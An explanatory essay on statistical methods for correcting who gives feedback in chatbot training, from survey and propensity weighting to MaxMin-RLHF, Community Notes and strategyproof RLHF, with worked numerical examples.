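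The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not individual ratings, annotators' demographics or the share of feedback from heavy users. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections and describing other sources. A company could disclose that it trained a model on user feedback without revealing that most of that feedback came from a few thousand people.

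## Can reweighting the feedback correct for who gave it?

In the imaginary chatbot with 1,000 users, 64.5% of the ratings favoured style A, although only 43% of users did. A developer that knows which ratings came from heavy users can correct this with survey weights, which pollsters use when their respondents don't match the population. Each rating gets the weight

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the feedback

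Heavy users are 10% of users but supply 82% of the ratings, so each of their ratings gets a weight of 0.1225. Light users are 90% of users but supply 18% of the ratings, so each of theirs gets a weight of 4.9. After weighting, support for A is 43%, the true figure.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. One light user's rating now counts as much as 40 ratings from heavy users, so the result depends mostly on the 22 or so light users who left a rating that week. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size:

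effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each rating. If all the weights are equal, this is just the number of ratings. Here it is 28, so the week's 122 ratings carry about as much information as 28 ratings from a random sample of users. The margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to 18.

Unlike the original bias, this error shrinks as ratings accumulate. The margin of error falls to about 6 points after ten weeks, so a developer with the right weights can get a more accurate estimate by waiting.

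### Counting people or counting messages

Inverse propensity weighting weights each rating by one divided by the probability that the user would leave it. Heavy users rate 2% of their messages, so each of their ratings stands for 50 messages. Light users rate 0.5%, so each of theirs stands for 200. Support for A is then 56%, the same as when every message counts equally. To count people equally, the developer also has to divide each weight by the number of messages that person sends, which produces the survey weights again.

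According to *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025), the probabilities used in inverse propensity weighting must be correct and nonzero for the result to be unbiased. A chatbot fails the second condition if some of its users never rate anything, because they leave no ratings to give extra weight to.

Very small probabilities are also a problem because they produce large weights that can dominate the estimate, as *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes. If someone rates one message in 10,000, a single accidental tap would count as 10,000 messages. Developers can limit the largest weights, but this brings back some of the bias.

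Large weights also help anyone who wants to manipulate the result. Suppose a campaign for style A opens ten accounts that look like light users, and each leaves one rating. Support for A rises from 64.5% to 67% in the unweighted pool, but from 43% to 60% in the weighted estimate.

### When the people who rate are unusual

Using survey weights means assuming that light users who leave ratings want the same things as light users who don't. Suppose instead that light users who prefer A are twice as likely to rate as those who prefer B. A would get 57% of light users' ratings, although only 40% of light users prefer it. The weighted estimate would be 58%, still 15 points too high.

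Weighting by more traits helps only if those traits are related to people's preferences. If age has nothing to do with liking style A, weighting by age leaves the error unchanged. Even a relevant trait may explain only part of the error. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tried to estimate a property of all of a model's answers from only the correct ones. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem removed 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%.

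Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested what happens when dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. They took a public dataset of chatbot answers and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and discarded about half that fitted none of them. They then simulated users who rated some topics more than others, and who were often more likely to rate a bad answer than a good one. The true share of good answers was 62.5%. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate missed it by:

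| Most that a bad answer could raise the chance of a rating | Raw average | Weighted by topic | Model with assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No increase | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting the feedback by topic removed almost all of the error when only topic affected who responded, but it left most of the error when dissatisfaction also affected who responded.

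The ratings alone cannot correct for who gave them, because different levels of satisfaction can produce the same ratings. Suppose 10,000 messages on one topic receive 300 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down. Half the users might be satisfied, with everyone rating 6% of the time. Or 90% might be satisfied and rate 3.3% of the time, while the dissatisfied 10% rate 30% of the time.

Morandi and Viswanathan's best model chooses between such explanations by starting from the assumption that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often. They argue that an operator can read these rates off its feedback dashboard. But a dashboard shows only the number of thumbs up and thumbs down, and calculating the rates also requires knowing how many users are satisfied, which is the unknown. The assumed 7% was also exactly the average rate in their simulation, which gave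 the model an unusually good starting point. Its estimate was still suitably cautious, with a range of 38% to 72% for the true share when bad answers could be up to ten times as likely to get a rating.

Implicit feedback adds another difficulty, because an answer that nobody copied may still have been good. Wang and colleagues developed a method that estimates liking and copying separately. They compared it with plain inverse propensity weighting on three preference datasets with simulated copying. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. Plain weighting lowered the first figure to 6%, left the second at 15% and raised the third to 59%. Estimating liking and copying separately raised the three figures to 31%, 52% and 79%.

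### Copying the annotators who are missing

Reweighting can also correct for an unrepresentative panel of annotators. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose repeating the labels of underrepresented annotators until the panel matches the population. (This PAIR is unrelated to the recommender method for niche tastes of the same name.) They tested the method on 3,000 tweets labelled for offensive language and hate speech.

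They simulated a population in which half the people were less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half were more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained a small language model on each of four sets of labels:

| Training data | Labels per tweet from lenient annotators | From strict annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
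| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The main measure was calibration, the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the original annotators who had called it offensive. With the unbalanced panels, the gap widened as the two groups grew further apart, but with PAIR it stayed close to the gap for the representative panel. The models were about equally accurate at sorting tweets into offensive and inoffensive, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

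PAIR did not improve calibration on hate speech, which annotators had found in only about 17% of cases. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to its rarity and to the design of the simulation. The design seems to have mattered a lot. If nobody originally called a tweet hateful, the rate of hateful labels from lenient annotators could not fall below 0%, but the rate from strict ones could rise to, say, 20%. A balanced panel would then average 10% and an unbalanced one 7%. Because the test still treated 0% as correct, the unbalanced panel would look better for reasons unrelated to representation. On tweets where the original annotators had been closely split, PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech.

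Copying labels adds no information. The nine real labels for each tweet become 12, but their effective sample size is 8. The annotators in the experiment also differed systematically only by group. Real people in the same demographic group often disagree, as the research on individual annotators found, so three strict annotators may be a poor guide to the missing three.

### A test on chatbot preferences

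Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried weighting the PRISM comparisons of chatbot answers using a lottery designed to choose citizens' assemblies. The lottery draws panels that match the population and gives people from scarce groups as high a chance of selection as it can. They aimed to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

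They trained one model on the choices of a single panel of 145 people drawn this way. They trained a second on the choices of all 1,394 people, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn, and a third, for comparison, on the same choices without weights. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write.

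The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The single-panel model beat the unweighted one 62% of the time. Weighting helped the 8-billion-parameter model more than the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

The 52% result is a small effect, and it may not come from the demographic weighting. The weighted version also gave each person a fixed total influence, however many comparisons they had made. The researchers did not test the two changes separately.

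The single panel's larger lead is harder to explain. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so representativeness alone should help both models. The researchers drew only one panel, so its larger lead may be due to chance. Its model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the others, although it still came first when they shortened its training. The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

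*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights preference data for a different purpose, to build reward models specialised for a chosen target dataset. The people who supplied that dataset then largely determine whose feedback counts as valuable.

### Capping each person's influence

Capping each person's influence is simpler than demographic weighting. If the developer divides each rating's weight by the number of ratings that person left, everyone who rates has the same total weight. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's age or religion, or even identify heavy users. Facebook's Sparing Sharing proposal had a similar aim, but it acted on posts that hyperactive users favoured.

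In the 1,000-user example, capping each user at one vote barely helps after a week. By then, about 64 heavy users and 22 light users would have rated something, and A would have 62% support. After a year, nearly all the heavy users and about 655 of the 900 light users would have done so, and support for A would fall to 44%. The developer therefore has to allow time for light users to appear in the data. Short A/B tests have a similar bias, which the jackknife can partly correct.

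A cap on each person's influence depends on knowing which ratings come from the same person. If it is applied per account, someone with ten accounts counts as ten people, while a family sharing one account counts as one. A cap also can't represent people who never rate. Still, it avoids the largest weights and needs little personal data, so it is a sensible first step.

### Choosing the panel directly

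Developers usually choose weights to match a population, but sometimes they want certain people to have more say. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) introduced a method in which the designer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The system then draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.

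The designer can see which jurors would dissent and find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. This makes explicit the choice of people that a majority vote hides.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for detecting toxic comments. Compared with the juries implied by a large existing dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications, but the experiment does not show that the new classifications were better.

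No real jury meets, so the method depends on predicting accurately what each person would say. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. The jury can't include anyone whose group is missing from the data, and whoever chooses the jury could fill it with people who share their views.

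### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose judging a chatbot by the group it serves worst. Training looks for the model π that maximises

min over groups [average reward for that group] − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The developer may not know who belongs to which group, so the method first works that out from people's choices:

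1. Start with two or more reward models, and assign each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own members.
3. Repeat until the groups settle.
4. Train the chatbot, at each step raising the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

The experiments used GPT-4 to imitate users with conflicting tastes. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%. The method sorted all the simulated users into the right groups within four rounds.

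For one pair of groups, a chatbot trained with MaxMin beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on a ten-to-one mixture did so 55% and 45% of the time. The test used 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The smaller group did worse under a single reward model in all three pairs, and that consistency is more convincing than any one figure.

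MaxMin can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose one answer is worth 9 points to the majority and 3 to a minority, and another is worth 5 to the majority and 4 to the minority. MaxMin chooses the second, even if the minority is only 1% of users, so the majority loses 4 points and the minority gains 1. The rule also assumes that a point means the same to both groups, which a reward model trained on comparisons can't establish. *MPO* (2025) adds that training can be unstable and costly, because the developer has to train several reward models and balance competing goals.

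### Favouring agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the system that adds readers' corrections to posts on X, looks for notes that people with opposing views find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the original version in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's earlier name. It predicts user u's rating of note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

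r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is a general baseline and i(u) is how generous the rater is. The numbers f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, the product of the two numbers is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The term i(n) is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The system published a note if i(n) was at least 0.40.

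Nobody tells the program which side anyone is on. It fits all the numbers to past ratings by minimising

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i(u)² + i(n)² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f(u)² + f(n)²)

where the penalties apply to every rater and note. Because the penalty on i is five times the penalty on f, the program explains a rating by viewpoint whenever it can.

Suppose ten people rate a note helpful, and their baseline and generosity add up to 0.4. If all ten have a viewpoint of +1, the program attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, so i(n) is only 0.10. If the ten approvals come from five people at +1 and five at −1, viewpoint can't explain why both sides approve, so i(n) is 0.59 and the system publishes the note.

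The system also removed raters who agreed with its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This filter and a check on note authors together excluded about half of the raters. Like the test questions used to screen annotators, the filter keeps out careless people but could also exclude thoughtful dissenters.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on random samples of Twitter users. In the survey they used to choose among several algorithms, people who saw this algorithm's notes were 41% less likely than others to agree with a misleading post. People who saw notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful were 22% less likely to agree. In a later survey with new notes, the reduction for this algorithm was 26%. The 41% result may have been partly luck, since the researchers were picking the best of several algorithms, and the later survey also included notes slightly below the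 standard for publication. The algorithm's advantage in perceived helpfulness was about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official version still uses a single scale of viewpoints to avoid overfitting, and X expects to add more scales as the data grow. With one scale, the program can treat people as allies because they are on the same side of the main division, even if they disagree about the note's subject.

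Research on how well Community Notes works is mixed. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), which aims to make the system harder to manipulate, cites one study that found notes reduce engagement with misleading posts and another that found the system vulnerable to biased and manipulative raters. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines coordinated manipulation of the core algorithm. It leaves out X's extra defences, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together and waiting for more ratings before confirming a note, so an attack that works against the core algorithm might still fail on X.

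A chatbot developer would struggle to copy this method directly. The notes in the original analysis averaged 18 ratings each, but usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer, so the developer would have to show the same answers to many people. The method also favours answers with broad appeal, which could be the wrong choice when a question matters to only a few people. And agreement across a political divide is weak evidence that a medical answer is correct, since patients of every party may like false reassurance.

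### Raters who exaggerate

When raters know how a developer combines their feedback, some may exaggerate to get their way. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A developer that adds up the two raters' preferences will choose A, which totals 1, over B, which totals 0.75.

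Now suppose the first rater acts as if brevity mattered three times as much, by choosing the shorter answer even when the difference is tiny. A then appears to be worth 2 in total and B 2.25, so the developer chooses B instead of A. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that in the worst case, one strategic rater can make an existing RLHF method choose an almost arbitrarily bad model. The rater does this by exaggerating about a quality that doesn't matter to anyone. A group can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, gaining influence by appearing worse served than it is.

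A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. By a classic theorem about voting, such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, it can therefore achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or one fortieth with 40 raters. This is a worst case, and ordinary disagreements about chatbot answers may be much milder.

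Their compromise is to estimate how much each rater values each quality, then take the median across raters. If three people value warmth at 1, 2 and 3, the average and the median are both 2. If the third claims to value it at 30, the average jumps to 11 but the median stays at 2. The method also uses cautious estimates to allow for limited data. The gain from lying then shrinks as each person rates more examples, provided the examples cover the possible answers well and the developer can vary each quality independently.

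Taking the median also discards information about how strongly people sincerely feel. If plain language is worth 0 to two people and 10 to a third who can't follow the answer without it, the median is 0. The method also needs many ratings from each person, which is realistic for paid annotators but not for the example's light users, who leave one rating every 40 weeks.

### Asking people who would otherwise stay silent

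These methods all start from feedback that people have already given. A developer can instead ask randomly chosen users for feedback. If 28 randomly chosen users in the 1,000-user example all answered, the result would be about as precise as the week's 122 weighted ratings. It would also be unbiased even if light users who normally rate differ from those who don't.

When requesting feedback, the developer should choose a user at random and then one of that user's messages. If it chose messages at random instead, heavy users would receive more than half of the requests. If the developer wants more detail about light users, it can ask more of them and then weight the answers to restore the balance. These weights are more reliable than estimated ones because the developer set each user's chance of being asked, although it still doesn't control who answers.

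Requests for feedback interrupt people, and some will tap anything to dismiss them. Showing the two answers in random order keeps careless taps from favouring either style. If a fifth of users always tap the answer on the left, measured support for style A will be 44% instead of 43%.

For advice whose effects take time to appear, the developer could ask the user for feedback a week later and show the original answer as a reminder. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments suggest that people judge better once they know the outcome. The survey should also reach people who have stopped using the chatbot. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and 10% of the satisfied and 30% of the dissatisfied leave within a week. A survey inside the app would then reach only the remaining users, about 66% of whom are satisfied.

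Paying light users $5 each for 400 replies would cost $2,000, while Lambert puts even one of the smaller orders of professional preference data at around $500,000. The sample would be too small to train a whole reward model but large enough to check one. Like any panel, though, these users could choose only among the answers they were shown, a limit that Zhang and colleagues describe.

A small random survey is most useful when combined with the larger pool of ordinary ratings. The topic with 10,000 messages had 300 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down. If a survey of 400 of those messages, chosen at random, found that 90% of the users were satisfied, then satisfied users rate about 3.3% of the time and dissatisfied users about 30%. With sampling error, the second figure could be anywhere from 23% to 43%, but the survey would still rule out the explanation that half the users were unhappy. The developer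 could use these rates to interpret later thumbs ratings, and repeat the survey whenever a change to the chatbot or its rating buttons might affect who responds.
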